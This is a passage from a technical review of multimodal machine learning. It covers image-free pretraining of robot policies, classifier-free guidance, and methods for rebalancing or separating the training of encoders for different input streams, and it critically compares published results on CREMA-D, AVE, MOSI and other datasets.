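The blur may also have helped by keeping the policy from memorising what the training objects looked like, which would improve results on new objects even without force. Training an images-only policy with the same blur would separate this effect from any increased use of force. The policy attended more to force than to the images when the arms touched the box, which is some evidence that it did use force more.

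### Training a robot policy without images

In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) hid the images completely during one stage of training. They had first tested whether an ordinary vision-language-action model follows simple instructions such as "move upward to approach the target". They kept the instruction and the robot's state fixed and changed the image, in 100 cases per condition.

| Image | Movements in the instructed direction |
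|---|---|
| The one recorded with the instruction | 98% |
| None | 63% |
| Another image from the same scene | 66% |
| An image from a movement in the opposite direction | 35% |

Chance is 50%. A missing image is unusual input, so the 63% alone would be weak evidence. The last row is more convincing, because when the image suggested the movement opposite to the instruction, the policy moved against the instruction more often than with it.

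Lin and colleagues first trained a robot policy without images to teach it the link between words and movements directly. They cut 9,560 robot demonstrations into short segments. A vision-language model proposed the segments and wrote an instruction for each, and people removed the poor ones. This left 33,116 segments averaging 46 frames, compared with 288 for the original demonstrations. The policy learned to predict each movement from the instruction and the robot's state. They then fine-tuned it with images on the final tasks.

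As a control, they pretrained the same model on the same segments with the images restored. They also tried training first without images and then with them, and mixing examples with and without images in one stage. Mixing them is similar to applying modality dropout to the images.

| Pretraining | MetaWorld (simulated) | LIBERO (simulated) | Real robot | Real robot, noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
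| None | 69.7% | 92.9% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
| With images | 79.8% | 94.4% | 48.3% | 42.5% |
| Without images | 83.0% | 95.3% | 81.7% | 67.5% |
| Without images, then with them | 86.8% | 96.3% | not reported | not reported |
| Mixed | 87.5% | 95.8% | 83.3% | 70.0% |

The gains were largest on the real robot, where the policy had to press one of four buttons, put a book in one of three places or put a drink in one of nine. Within each task, the starting scene was the same for every target, so the policy needed the instruction to choose. The policy can infer the task from most LIBERO scenes, which would explain the small gains there. Each real-robot figure comes from only 40 or 60 trials, but the difference between 48.3% and 81.7% is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

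After pretraining without images, the policy moved in the instructed direction in 99% of cases, and in 95% when its state readings came from a movement in the opposite direction. Lin and colleagues ran this test before fine-tuning and with the images hidden, so it doesn't show whether the finished policy would still follow an instruction that conflicts with the image.

### Classifier-free guidance

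Many image generators also train with a missing input, but for a different purpose. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from noise and removing a little of it at each step, guided by a condition such as a written description. During training, engineers drop the description from some examples, often about a tenth, so that one network learns to predict the noise both with and without it. When generating a picture, classifier-free guidance combines the two predictions:

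$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t,\varnothing) + w\,\bigl[\epsilon(x_t,c)-\epsilon(x_t,\varnothing)\bigr]$$

Here $x_t$ is the partly noisy picture, $c$ is the description and $\varnothing$ is the placeholder for a missing description. A weight $w$ of 1 gives the ordinary conditional prediction, and a larger weight exaggerates the difference the description makes. If one value in the prediction is 0.2 without the description and 0.5 with it, a weight of 3 gives 1.1.

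Guidance increases the influence of the description at generation time, but it doesn't show that the model learned the description well. If the model ignores the description, the difference between its predictions with and without it is zero, and no guidance weight will change the picture. If the model has learned the colours in "red cube on a blue sphere" but not the arrangement, guidance can strengthen the colours and still leave the cube in the wrong place. Fang and colleagues' method for robot instructions uses the same formula and has the same weakness.

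Modality dropout usually hides the dominant input so that the network learns more from a neglected one. Guidance training hides the condition itself, which gives the network slightly fewer chances to learn from it.

### When the answer needs both inputs

Modality dropout trains the network to use each stream alone, but some answers depend on a combination of streams. In the XOR task, the network can't learn the rule from examples with a hidden bit. If training keeps both bits in only a third of examples, the network has to learn the rule from that third. It can still do so, because it can learn to answer "50%" when a bit is missing. It is more likely to fail to learn a combination when single streams also contain weak clues, since examples with a hidden stream train it to rely on those clues.

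Kontras, Gagaleska and colleagues (2026) give the network the opposite incentive in *SynIB*. They also corrupt one stream at a time, but penalise the network if it stays confident:

$$L = L_{\text{full}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(y\mid \tilde x_1,x_2)\,\Vert\,r(y)\bigr)$$

Here $L_{\text{full}}$ is the usual loss on complete inputs, $\tilde x_1$ is the corrupted stream, $q$ is the network's prediction, and $r$ gives every class the same probability. The same penalty applies when the other stream is corrupted.

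A test of the penalty used artificial data in which 10% of examples required an XOR of the two streams and a single stream was enough for the rest. Ordinary training reached 94.4% accuracy overall but only 50.1% on the XOR examples. Adding the penalty raised accuracy to 98.3% overall and 88.6% on the XOR examples.

Gradient starvation doesn't explain the original failure. The XOR examples produced the strongest gradients of any group, and the network memorised them, with training loss falling to zero while the loss on new XOR examples rose. The main benefit of modality dropout is that it boosts a weak error signal, which would probably not have helped here.

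On real data, Kontras and colleagues' method beat the best alternative by 3.0 points for hateful memes, 7.8 for sarcasm and 3.6 for humour on the test examples that every unimodal model got wrong. Over the full test sets, it ranged from 0.9 points worse to 3.8 points better. The alternatives included four balancing methods but not modality dropout, so the argument that modality dropout weakens interactions still rests mostly on theory.

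Hiding parts of the input doesn't have to weaken interactions between inputs. *InfMasking* (2026), which also uses masking, reports that the share of its model's behaviour due to these interactions rose from 0.25% to 8.91% on one dataset and from 3.81% to 6.73% on another.

Whether to reward or penalise confidence when an input is missing also depends on the conditions in which the network will be used. If two sensors provide the same information, the network should stay confident when one fails, and modality dropout trains it to do so. Penalising that confidence could make the network needlessly uncertain.

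## Rebalancing losses and gradients between inputs

Some remedies change how fast each encoder learns, by rescaling its gradient or reweighting the loss, rather than altering the inputs as modality dropout does. Gradient-Blending is one of these methods, but it requires extra training runs that most later ones avoid.

### Measuring learning speed

Wu and colleagues based their balancing algorithm on the greedy learner hypothesis, their proposal that a network neglects the inputs it learns from more slowly. Each branch of their network has its own loss. In the gesture recogniser, the colour branch can lower its loss by learning from colour or by using the depth information that the fusion modules supply. If the network learns faster from depth, the colour encoder has little error left to reduce.

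The conditional utilization rate detects this only after training, so Wu and colleagues track a cheaper quantity, the conditional learning speed. They measure how much a training step $i$ changes a set of weights $\theta$ by the squared size of the gradient $G$ relative to that of the weights, $\mu(\theta;i)=\lVert G\rVert^2/\lVert\theta\rVert^2$. Let $\theta_c$ be the colour branch's own weights and $\theta'_c$ the fusion weights that carry depth information to its prediction. After $t$ steps, the conditional learning speed of depth given colour is

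$$s(\text{depth}\mid\text{colour}) = \log\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mu(\theta'_c;i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mu(\theta_c;i)}$$

If the fusion weights in the colour branch have changed four times as much as the colour weights, the speed of depth given colour is $\log 4$, or 1.39. If the fusion weights in the depth branch have changed half as much as the depth weights, the speed of colour given depth is −0.69. The difference of 2.08 means that the network is learning mainly from depth.

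When the difference exceeds a tolerance, such as 0.1, the next five training steps favour the input that the network is learning from more slowly. In those steps, the fusion modules rescale the colour features by average multipliers from earlier clips, so the colour branch receives no depth information about the current clip. As a control, Wu and colleagues chose at random between ordinary steps and steps that favour one input, a procedure that resembles modality dropout.

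| Data | Best single input | Ordinary joint training | Random choice | Guided by learning speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured and grey digits | 99.1% | 45.3% | 74.1% | 91.0% |
| Front and rear views of 3D objects | 89.3% | 90.1% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Gestures, trained from scratch | 77.6% | 79.8% | 79.9% | 80.2% |
| Gestures, pretrained | 79.0% | 83.2% | 82.6% | 83.8% |

The large gain is on an artificial task in which colour predicts the digit during training but hardly at all afterwards. On the 3D objects, random choice worked equally well, so measuring learning speed added nothing. The differences on gestures are smaller than the variation between the three runs of each method. Random choice also made the gesture network rely more evenly on its inputs than the guided version did, without making it more accurate.

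### Slowing the stronger encoder

Peng and colleagues designed the best-known method, OGM-GE (on-the-fly gradient modulation with generalization enhancement), for the late-fusion classifier of video and sound. The method compares the streams by the same ratio as the adaptive form of modality dropout. For each clip, let $s_a$ be the probability that the audio part of the score, with half of the bias $b$, gives to the correct class:

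$$s_a = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_a\varphi_a + \tfrac{b}{2}\right)_y \qquad\qquad \rho_a = \frac{\sum s_a}{\sum s_v}$$

The sums run over the current batch. A ratio $\rho_a$ above 1 means that the audio is ahead, and the method then multiplies the audio encoder's gradient $g_a$ by

$$k_a = 1-\tanh(\alpha\rho_a)$$

where $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The factor for the weaker encoder is 1. Each encoder then takes the step

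$$\theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a - \eta\,(k_a g_a + h_a)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $h_a$ is random noise.

Suppose the average probabilities are 0.6 for audio and 0.3 for video, so that $\rho_a=2$. With $\alpha=0.5$, the factor $k_a$ is 0.24. If one audio weight has a gradient of 0.4 and the noise is 0.05, a learning rate of 0.001 lowers that weight by about 0.00015 instead of 0.0004. The video gradient is no larger than before, so the video encoder benefits only because the audio encoder takes longer to remove the shared error.

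The formula has an abrupt threshold. With $\alpha=0.5$, the factor drops from 1 to 0.54 as soon as the ratio passes 1, so an encoder that is barely ahead loses almost half of its gradient. The successor method in *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* instead uses $1-\alpha\tanh(\rho-1)$, which falls gradually from 1 and, with the same $\alpha$, reaches 0.62 at a ratio of 2.

Gradients vary randomly from batch to batch, and earlier research had linked this variation to better performance on new data. Shrinking a gradient also shrinks this variation, so Peng and colleagues add Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the batch gradient.

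This noise alone produced most of the improvement. On CREMA-D, a collection of acted emotional speech, plain joint training scored 51.7%. Slowing the stronger encoder without noise gave 59.0%, noise without slowing gave 60.2%, and both together gave 61.9%. On VGGSound, noise alone accounted for 1.2 of the 1.5 points gained. Adding noise to both encoders doesn't favour either, so the full method's improvement is weak evidence that imbalance was the problem.

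Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the encoders in the joint network still didn't surpass the best unimodal model. They suggest that changing the optimisation may not be enough to solve the problem.

### What later methods measure and change

Later methods differ mainly in how they decide that an input is behind and how they respond. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (Kaffeza, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2026) divides them into methods that change gradients and those that change the loss.

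| Method | What it measures | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| OGM-GE | Probability each stream's part of the score gives to the correct class | The stronger encoder's gradient |
| AGM | Each stream's estimated contribution to the prediction | The encoders' gradients |
| PMR | Distance from each stream's features to typical features of each class | The weights in the loss |
| MMPareto | Conflict between the joint loss and per-stream losses | How their gradients are combined |
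| Probe-guided boosting | Accuracy of a probe on each encoder | The weaker encoder's gradient |
| PDMP | Accuracy of separately trained models | All encoders' gradients, by fixed factors |

AGM (adaptive gradient modulation) uses estimates inspired by Shapley values. These don't require the score to be a sum of separate parts, so AGM also suits networks with more complicated fusion.

Using a separate loss for each input, as Gradient-Blending does, can give an encoder gradients that conflict with those from the joint loss. MMPareto combines the gradients in a way that avoids such conflicts.

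Suppose an encoder has two weights, the joint loss has the gradient $(1, 0)$, and the encoder's own loss has the gradient $(-2, 1)$. Their sum is $(-1, 1)$, and a small step against it would raise the joint loss. The standard Pareto method chooses the shortest weighted average of the two gradients, which here is 0.7 times the first plus 0.3 times the second, or $(0.1, 0.3)$. A small step against this average lowers both losses.

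### Boosting the weaker encoder

Slowing one encoder helps the other only indirectly. An alternative is to enlarge the weaker encoder's gradient. Vo and colleagues argue that earlier attempts to do this failed because they relied on signals from the joint loss to compare the streams, and the stronger stream distorts those signals. Their method, probe-guided gradient boosting, uses a separate measurement.

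1. Attach a linear probe to each encoder, behind a stop-gradient.
2. Every 20 training steps, train the probes on half of the current batch and measure their accuracy on the other half. Keep a running average $\bar P_m$ for each stream $m$, in which each new measurement has a weight of 0.1.
3. Compute the utilization gap, $\delta = \max_j \bar P_j - \min_j \bar P_j$, and each stream's weakness, $w_m = (\max_j \bar P_j - \bar P_m)/(\delta+\epsilon)$. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.
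4. Set the boost to $s_m = \min(1+\alpha w_m,\ 2)$, so that it can't more than double a gradient.
5. Smooth the boost over time and multiply the encoder's gradient by it.

If the average probe accuracies are 90% for audio and 60% for video, the gap is 0.3 and the video's weakness is almost exactly 1. With $\alpha=0.75$, the video's gradient is multiplied by 1.75. The audio's gradient doesn't change unless an engineer adds OGM-GE, which shrinks it.

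Vo and colleagues prove that the boost disappears as the streams become balanced, but with two streams this happens only when the gap between them is about as small as $\epsilon$. The formula divides the gap by itself, so probe accuracies of 61% and 60% would still give a boost of 1.75. If nearly equal streams keep swapping rank, the smoothing spreads the boost between them.

The next table gives average accuracy over five runs with different random seeds, for six of the eight datasets.

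| Dataset | Joint training | OGM-GE | Boost alone | Boost and OGM-GE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 61.59% | 69.14% | 62.72% | 71.45% |
| AVE (events in videos) | 86.54% | 86.96% | 87.41% | 87.23% |
| Kinetics-Sounds | 79.05% | 77.25% | 79.17% | 77.33% |
| Sarcasm (tweets with pictures) | 82.40% | 81.81% | 82.44% | 81.76% |
| CMU-MOSI (film reviews) | 72.42% | 72.68% | 71.89% | 72.60% |
| CH-SIMS (Chinese video clips) | 70.42% | 72.47% | 69.80% | 72.43% |

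On CREMA-D, the combination beat joint training by 9.86 points, but OGM-GE alone accounted for 7.55 of those points. The remaining 2.31-point gain fell to 2.06 when Vo and colleagues increased the number of seeds to ten, and to 1.60 with fifteen. The 95% confidence interval with fifteen seeds was 0.59 to 2.62 points, so the boost probably does help on this dataset, though less than the original runs suggested.

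The combination did 1.72 points worse than joint training on Kinetics-Sounds and 0.64 points worse on Sarcasm. It also lost 4.56 points on AVE when the encoders started from random weights instead of pretrained ones, and 1.64 points on a food dataset with frozen encoders.

Probes provide direct evidence that the CREMA-D network learned more from the video. Probes trained on the finished visual encoder scored 55.5% with the combination and 46.1% after ordinary training, while the audio score fell by less than one percentage point. But better encoders don't guarantee a better joint network. InfoReg, a rival method, produced higher probe scores for both streams (60.8% and 58.0%) but lower overall accuracy, at 67.7% compared with the combination's 71.45%.

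### A controlled comparison on sentiment

Kaffeza and colleagues tested OGM-GE, AGM, PMR and ReconBoost, which trains the encoders in turn, on two datasets of videos in which people give opinions. They used three sentiment classes for CMU-MOSI and seven for CMU-MOSEI. They extracted fixed features from the text, sound and video, and gave each input its own small recurrent network. The plain baseline joined the networks' outputs and passed them to a shared classifier.

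The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each method and chose settings by validation loss. They also tested OGM-GE without its noise, and a version that amplifies the weaker gradient instead of shrinking the stronger one. The figures are average accuracies over five seeds.

| Method | MOSI, sound and video | MOSI, text and video | MOSEI, sound and video | MOSEI, text and video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
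| Plain late fusion | 54.93% | 74.35% | 32.55% | 43.99% |
| OGM-GE without noise | 53.30% | 75.04% | 32.67% | 44.15% |
| OGM-GE | 52.48% | 73.50% | 32.40% | 43.58% |
| Amplifying the weaker stream | 52.39% | 74.67% | 32.56% | 44.12% |
| AGM | 53.73% | 74.61% | 32.71% | 44.15% |
| PMR | 51.52% | 75.51% | 32.44% | 44.29% |
| ReconBoost | 47.29% | 74.79% | 33.14% | 44.78% |

No method beat plain late fusion in all four comparisons. With sound and video on MOSI, all six did worse. With text and video, five of the six did slightly better on both datasets, by 0.13 to 1.16 points. Because the methods in each comparison share one baseline, a few baseline runs that scored low by chance could explain these gains. Kaffeza and colleagues give no standard deviations for the averages, so it is hard to tell whether this happened.

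There may have been little to rebalance in some of these tests. In a later two-class version of the MOSI test with sound and video, four ways of weighting the streams all scored exactly 42.23%, including one chosen using the test labels. That would happen if the network gave nearly every clip the same answer. Such a result is little evidence of whether rebalancing works when both inputs are informative.

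The result for MOSI does agree with separate experiments by Vo and colleagues, in which OGM-GE, AGM, MMPareto and Gradient-Blending all scored within 0.3 points of joint training. Both studies used small networks on pre-extracted features, so neither shows what would happen if the encoders learned from raw video and sound.

### Fast learning and usefulness

Kaffeza and colleagues argue that balancing methods fail because they use how quickly a stream fits the training data as a measure of how much it helps on new data. A stream can reach a low training loss because it is informative, because the network has memorised it, or because it contains a shortcut. Losses and gradients look similar in all three cases. Researchers in audio-visual speech recognition had a related problem in the 1990s. Weights based on how well each stream explained the data proved unreliable, and choosing the weights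 to reduce classification errors worked better.

In an artificial task with one fast and one slow stream, OGM-GE slowed the fast stream in much the same way whether it was informative or a shortcut that stopped working at test time. When the fast stream was informative, test accuracy fell from 99.2% to 97.4%. When it was a shortcut, slowing it was the right response, but accuracy stayed at 10.1%, so even strong slowing didn't make the network learn the other stream well enough.

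In a second task, a hidden variable determined which of two streams held the answer, and finding that variable required an XOR of both streams. Plain fusion scored 88%, and OGM without noise lowered this to 76%. Kaffeza and colleagues conclude that training signals can't reveal information that exists only in the combination of streams. But the abrupt threshold may be partly responsible for the drop. The two streams had nearly identical losses throughout, so tiny differences could have determined which encoder lost a large share of its gradient. The smoother formula would have barely changed either gradient.

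This criticism partly applies to the probes in Vo and colleagues' method. The method tests each probe on clips that the probe hasn't just trained on, but the encoder has seen those clips in earlier passes through the data. Near the end of one CREMA-D run, the running averages were 94.6% for audio and 63.8% for video, a gap of 31 points. Probes trained afterwards on the finished encoders had an average gap of only 2.3 points. The large gap during training was therefore probably mostly because the audio encoder had memorised its clips.

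An alternative is to measure each input's usefulness on separate data. When Kaffeza and colleagues computed the balancing signals on a development set of 100 or 200 examples, the estimates became more stable, but the methods' accuracy didn't improve much. They attribute the limited improvement in accuracy to computing the signals from the loss on those examples instead of the accuracy.

They also argue that no single weighting of the streams suits every example. On a two-class version of MOSI, the best single set of fusion weights gave 79.9% accuracy, while choosing the best weights for each clip gave 88.6%. This comparison overstates what a real system could gain, because it uses the correct answers to choose each clip's weights, and trying several weightings gives several chances to be right. The comparison also only changes the fusion weights of an already trained network. OGM-GE changes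 how the encoders learn, so 79.9% isn't a limit on what it could reach.

Rebalancing doesn't necessarily fail just because fitting and usefulness are different. A method can slow learning from a useful stream for a while and still let the network use that stream fully later. The slowdown does the most harm when training ends before the slowed encoder has caught up, or when that encoder held most of the useful information.

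### Whether balance is the right goal

Balancing methods push the streams towards equal influence on the prediction, although Peng and colleagues themselves note that streams don't usually contribute equally. In *PDMP*, Wei, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that the stream with the highest unimodal accuracy should instead dominate training.

One measure of influence is the ratio of the total size of the audio scores to that of the video scores. On CREMA-D, moving this ratio to 1 improved accuracy, but a ratio of 0.71, which favours video, was better still. On AVE, moving it to 1 reduced accuracy.

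PDMP (performance-dominant modality prioritization) first trains a unimodal model on each stream. It then prioritizes the stream with the highest final accuracy, multiplying its gradient by a factor such as 15. If another stream learns faster at first, PDMP divides that stream's gradient by the same factor. If the priority stream is the fastest, PDMP multiplies both gradients by this factor.

| Method | CREMA-D | AVE | Kinetics-Sounds |
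|---|---|---|---|
| Audio alone | 57.27% | 62.16% | 48.67% |
| Video alone | 62.17% | 31.40% | 52.36% |
| Plain joint training | 58.83% | 66.15% | 64.97% |
| OGM-GE | 64.34% | 65.62% | 66.35% |
| AGM | 67.21% | 64.50% | 65.61% |
| PMR | 65.12% | 63.62% | 65.01% |
| Plain joint training, learning rate 15 times higher | 63.45% | 69.16% | 68.13% |
| PDMP | 80.21% | 71.28% | 72.18% |

In the AVE column, all three balancing methods did worse than plain joint training, which is evidence against balancing. Audio is a much better input there and already learns faster, so slowing it removes useful information from the prediction.

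The column less clearly supports PDMP's own explanation. On AVE, PDMP multiplies both encoders' gradients by 15, so it doesn't favour either stream. Raising the learning rate of the whole network by the same factor gave 3.0 of the 5.1 points that PDMP gained. Wei and colleagues suggest that the rest comes from speeding up the encoders without disturbing the final classifier. That is plausible, but it doesn't involve giving either stream priority.

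CREMA-D is a better test of unequal treatment, since PDMP multiplies the video gradient by 15 and divides the audio gradient by 15. This scored 16.8 points higher than the faster learning rate. However, balancing methods also strengthen video on CREMA-D, because audio is ahead during joint training. The experiment shows that favoring video much more strongly than those methods do worked better in this setup.

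Wei and colleagues also argue mathematically that each stream's weight should be proportional to the information it carries about the label, but this isn't true in general. In the case of two partial clues, one stream shows the vehicle and the other carries the horn, and each provides one of the two bits needed to identify the label. If each stream produces a score of +1 or −1, equal weights give a sum of zero for two of the four labels. The sum can't distinguish those two labels, so it carries only 1.5 bits. Weights of 1 and 2 give each label a different sum, which carries all 2 bits, even though the streams are equally informative.

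Ranking streams by accuracy alone also ignores what each stream adds to the others. Giving all streams equal influence and prioritizing the best stream are both rough substitutes for using conditional mutual information, which is much harder to measure.

### Why the results conflict

CREMA-D appears in nearly all of this research, and the same method gives very different gains on it.

| Experiment | Plain joint training | With OGM or OGM-GE | Gain, in points |
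|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, ordinary gradient descent | 51.7% | 61.9% | 10.2 |
| Peng and colleagues, Adam | 49.7% | 54.6% | 4.9 |
| *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* | 66.9% | 74.6% | 7.7 |
| Vo and colleagues, one frame per clip | 60.3% | 62.5% | 2.2 |
| Vo and colleagues, three frames per clip | 61.6% | 69.1% | 7.5 |
| Wei and colleagues | 58.8% | 64.3% | 5.5 |

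The scores for plain joint training differ by 17 points, which is more than OGM-GE gained in any of these experiments. The plain network from 2024 beat the balanced network from 2022, 66.9% to 61.9%. Batch size explains some of the difference between the plain scores. In the 2024 experiments, reducing it from 128 clips to 32 raised plain accuracy from 61.9% to 66.9%. Smaller batches make gradients noisier, as does the noise in OGM-GE, so a poorly tuned baseline can make a balancing method look better than it is.

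The better CREMA-D stream differs between experiments. Audio alone beat video alone by about 10 points in both Peng and colleagues' experiments and the 2024 ones, but video did better by 5 points in Wei and colleagues'. A rule that prioritises the better stream would therefore favour audio in some setups and video in others.

Tuning also affects how the rival methods score. On CREMA-D, AGM scored 4.2 points below plain joint training in Vo and colleagues' comparison but 8.4 points above it in Wei and colleagues'. Vo and colleagues used AGM's published settings without retuning them for their network. Wei and colleagues halved MMPareto's usual learning rate to match the other methods, although their results show that a higher rate helps.

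Results also depend on how researchers choose when to stop training. Vo and colleagues report each run at the epoch with the best test accuracy. This raises every method's score but favours methods whose accuracy fluctuates most. The test set has only 744 clips, so an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 1.7 points from the choice of clips alone.

The optimiser can cancel the effect of rescaling an encoder's gradients. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. If a method multiplies every gradient in an encoder by 1.75, that estimate grows by the same factor, and the steps stay the same size. The cancellation is only partial when the factor varies during training. Vo and colleagues measured this effect on MOSI, where an average boost of 1.48 for the audio encoder made its steps only 1.17 times as large. On CREMA-D, with ordinary gradient descent,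 a boost of 1.64 made the video encoder's steps 1.50 times as large.

Adding the boost to OGM-GE lowered accuracy on MOSI by 0.09 points with Adam and raised it by 1.69 points with ordinary gradient descent. But the network trained with gradient descent scored only 57.6%, compared with 72.6% for the one trained with Adam, so switching optimisers to benefit from the boost would have lowered accuracy overall.

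Kaffeza and colleagues used Adam for their main comparison, which probably weakened OGM-GE and AGM. Adam can't explain all the results, because PMR and ReconBoost do more than rescale gradients, and they didn't reliably perform better either.

How much rebalancing can recover depends on the dataset. On CREMA-D, joint training had left the visual encoder undertrained, and rebalancing improved it. On MOSI and CH-SIMS, boosting barely changed what probes could extract from the weaker inputs. Text alone is nearly sufficient on those datasets, and the sound and video features may contain little additional information.

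The effect of slowing an encoder depends especially on the amount of training data. On AVE, combining boosting with OGM-GE gained 0.69 points with pretrained encoders but lost 4.56 points when both encoders were trained from scratch on about 3,300 clips. Boosting alone helped slightly in both cases. Vo and colleagues conclude that when both encoders are undertrained, slowing either one does more harm than good.

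## Training encoders separately

Rebalancing adjusts how strongly each encoder responds to a shared error signal. An engineer can instead give each encoder its own loss. In the video-and-sound classifier, the audio encoder then keeps receiving a large error signal until the audio features start to predict the class, even if the video features already predict it confidently.

*Boosting Multimodal Learning via Disentangled Gradient Learning* compares the two situations directly. Let $s_c$ be the audio's score for class $c$ and $r_c$ the video's. The probabilities of the true class $y$ are

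$$p_y^{\text{alone}} = \frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_c e^{s_c}} \qquad\qquad p_y^{\text{joint}} = \frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_c e^{s_c}\,e^{r_c-r_y}}$$

If the video favours the true class, the factor $e^{r_c-r_y}$ is below 1 for every wrong class, so the joint probability of the true class is higher than with audio alone and the error is smaller. Audio can reduce the video encoder's error in the same way, which would explain why even the stronger encoder often ends up worse than one trained alone. But when the video favours a wrong class, the joint error can be larger than the audio's own error. Joint training then pushes the audio encoder to correct the video's mistakes, which fully separate training doesn't do.

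There are several degrees of separation. The table runs from the least contact between the streams to the most.

| Method | What changes an encoder | Where the streams meet |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Its own loss | In the average of the finished predictions |
| Frozen encoders | Its own loss | In a fusion layer trained afterwards |
| Disentangled gradients | Its own loss | In a fusion layer trained at the same time |
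| Alternating updates | Mostly its own loss, in turn with the others | In a shared classifier or a shared target |
| Unimodal teachers | The joint loss, plus a loss for copying a separately trained encoder | Throughout training |
| Pretraining, then fine-tuning | Its own loss, then the joint loss | Throughout the second stage |

### Unimodal and paired features

Du and colleagues distinguish between unimodal features, which a network can learn from one stream, and paired features, which it can learn only from the streams together. The sound of a horn is a unimodal feature, and the mismatch between words and tone in sarcasm is a paired one.

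The theory of modality laziness assumes that a network learns the most predictive features first and stops when it fits every training example. In the worked example, a model trained on either stream alone needs three features to fit four training examples, so an ensemble of the two has six. A joint network can pick the best features from both streams and needs only three, or two if a strong paired feature is available. It therefore has fewer other features to use when a new example lacks one of them. The theory assumes the order of learning instead of deriving it from gradient descent, though the order fits the evidence on simplicity bias.

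Joint training can weaken an encoder much more than it did on VGGSound. On UCF101, a collection of videos of 101 human actions, an optical-flow encoder scored 75.0% when trained alone, but 48.1% after joint training with a linear fusion layer and 7.7% with attention-based fusion. With OGM-GE it recovered to 65.0%, but with Gradient-Blending it reached only 44.5%. Changing the optimiser didn't solve the problem either. With six different optimisers on VGGSound, the jointly trained visual encoder never scored above 19.7%, compared with 23.2% when trained alone.

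### Ensembles and teachers

Du and colleagues propose two remedies. The unimodal ensemble averages the predictions of separately trained models. The unimodal teacher method trains a new joint network but also makes each encoder $\varphi_m$ imitate the features of a frozen encoder $\varphi'_m$ that was trained alone:

$$L = L_{\text{joint}} + 50\sum_m \mathrm{MSE}(\varphi_m,\varphi'_m)$$

MSE is the mean squared difference. The imitation loss gives each encoder an error signal that the other stream can't shrink, while the joint loss still lets the encoder learn paired features.

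To choose between the methods, they train a linear classifier on both frozen encoders and compare it with averaging. They use teachers if the classifier does better and the ensemble otherwise.

| Data | Plain joint training | Averaged predictions | Classifier on frozen encoders | Unimodal teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGSound | 49.5% | 46.1% | 51.0% | 53.5% |
| Kinetics-400 | 74.3% | 74.8% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
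| UCF101 | 82.3% | 86.8% | 84.4% | not reported |
| ModelNet40 (3D objects) | 90.1% | 91.9% | 91.7% | not reported |

The chosen method beat the rebalancing methods on every dataset, though sometimes narrowly. The best of those scored 50.6%, 75.8%, 84.0% and 91.4%.

The rule for choosing is less convincing. On ModelNet40, the deciding difference was about five objects out of 2,468, and the rule was never checked against its alternative there because entries are missing. In *ReconBoost*, Hua, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran both methods on ModelNet40 in their own setup. Teachers scored 90.1%, while the ensemble, which the rule recommends, scored 85.4%.

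The rule also probably doesn't detect paired features. A linear classifier adds a score from each stream, so, like an average, it can't compute an XOR. It can only weight the streams better than an average does. On VGGSound, the audio model is about twice as accurate as the video model, so equal weights were probably a poor choice.

Du and colleagues' other evidence for paired features has a similar weakness. On ten selected VGGSound classes, the joint network averaged 39.5% accuracy, more than the two unimodal accuracies added together (32.7%). But combining two unimodal models can also beat the sum of their accuracies, without any paired features. Suppose each label combines one of three vehicles with one of three horns, and one stream identifies the vehicle while the other identifies the horn. Each unimodal model is right a third of the time, but adding their scores gives the right answer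 every time.

Most of the benefit of teachers on VGGSound came from better encoders. When Du and colleagues trained each encoder alone with a teacher and then fitted a linear classifier on both, accuracy was 53.0%. Adding the joint loss during training raised accuracy to 53.5%, although the encoders were slightly worse on their own. For comparison, modality dropout reached 51.4%.

### When pretraining is not enough

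Freezing the encoders preserves their features but doesn't end the competition, because the parts of the fusion layer still share an error signal. On UCF101, Du and colleagues split a classifier trained on frozen encoders into two halves. The optical-flow half scored 52.9%, compared with 75.0% for the original optical-flow model, and the frames half scored 68.2%, compared with 77.1%. Halves trained together may not work well separately, but averaging the original models' predictions also scored 2.4 points higher than the combined classifier.

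Unfreezing the encoders afterwards did not improve accuracy on VGGSound. Du and colleagues tried four learning rates for the encoders, and accuracy ranged from 49.4% to 51.0%, compared with 51.0% when the encoders stayed frozen. At the highest rate, the encoders themselves also got worse, with the visual one falling from 23.2% to 21.9%. On Kinetics, pretraining followed by fine-tuning had left the network less accurate than one using the frames alone.

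The network may learn little in the second stage. If each encoder already fits the training examples on its own, the joint error is small from the start, so the network gets only a weak signal for learning how the streams combine.

### Taking turns

Alternating methods update one stream at a time. In MLA, which Zhang, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Representation Learning by Alternating Unimodal Adaptation*, introduced, each training step uses a single stream. The encoders differ, but all of them feed the same classifier, which could forget one stream while learning from the next. MLA therefore multiplies the classifier's gradient by a matrix $P$ that shrinks changes along the average features $\bar h$ of earlier streams:

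$$P \leftarrow P - \frac{P\,\bar h\,\bar h^{\top}P}{\alpha+\bar h^{\top}P\,\bar h}$$

If $P$ starts as the identity matrix, $\bar h=(1,0)$ and $\alpha=0.01$, later changes along the first direction shrink to about 1% of their size, while changes along the second are unaffected.

At test time, MLA weights each stream's prediction by $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is its entropy, so more confident predictions count more. For example, entropies of 0.2 and 1.2 give normalized weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

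| Version, on CREMA-D | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain joint training | 61.6% |
| Alternation alone | 66.3% |
| Alternation with confidence weights | 72.8% |
| Alternation with corrected classifier gradients | 74.5% |
| Full MLA | 79.7% |

Alternation alone gave the same score the researchers report for separately trained encoders with late fusion, so the other 13.4 points came from the two additions. The confidence weights don't change the encoders. Training settings also affect the score. MLA scored 73.1% in the experiments on disentangled gradients, which used larger batches and fewer passes through the data.

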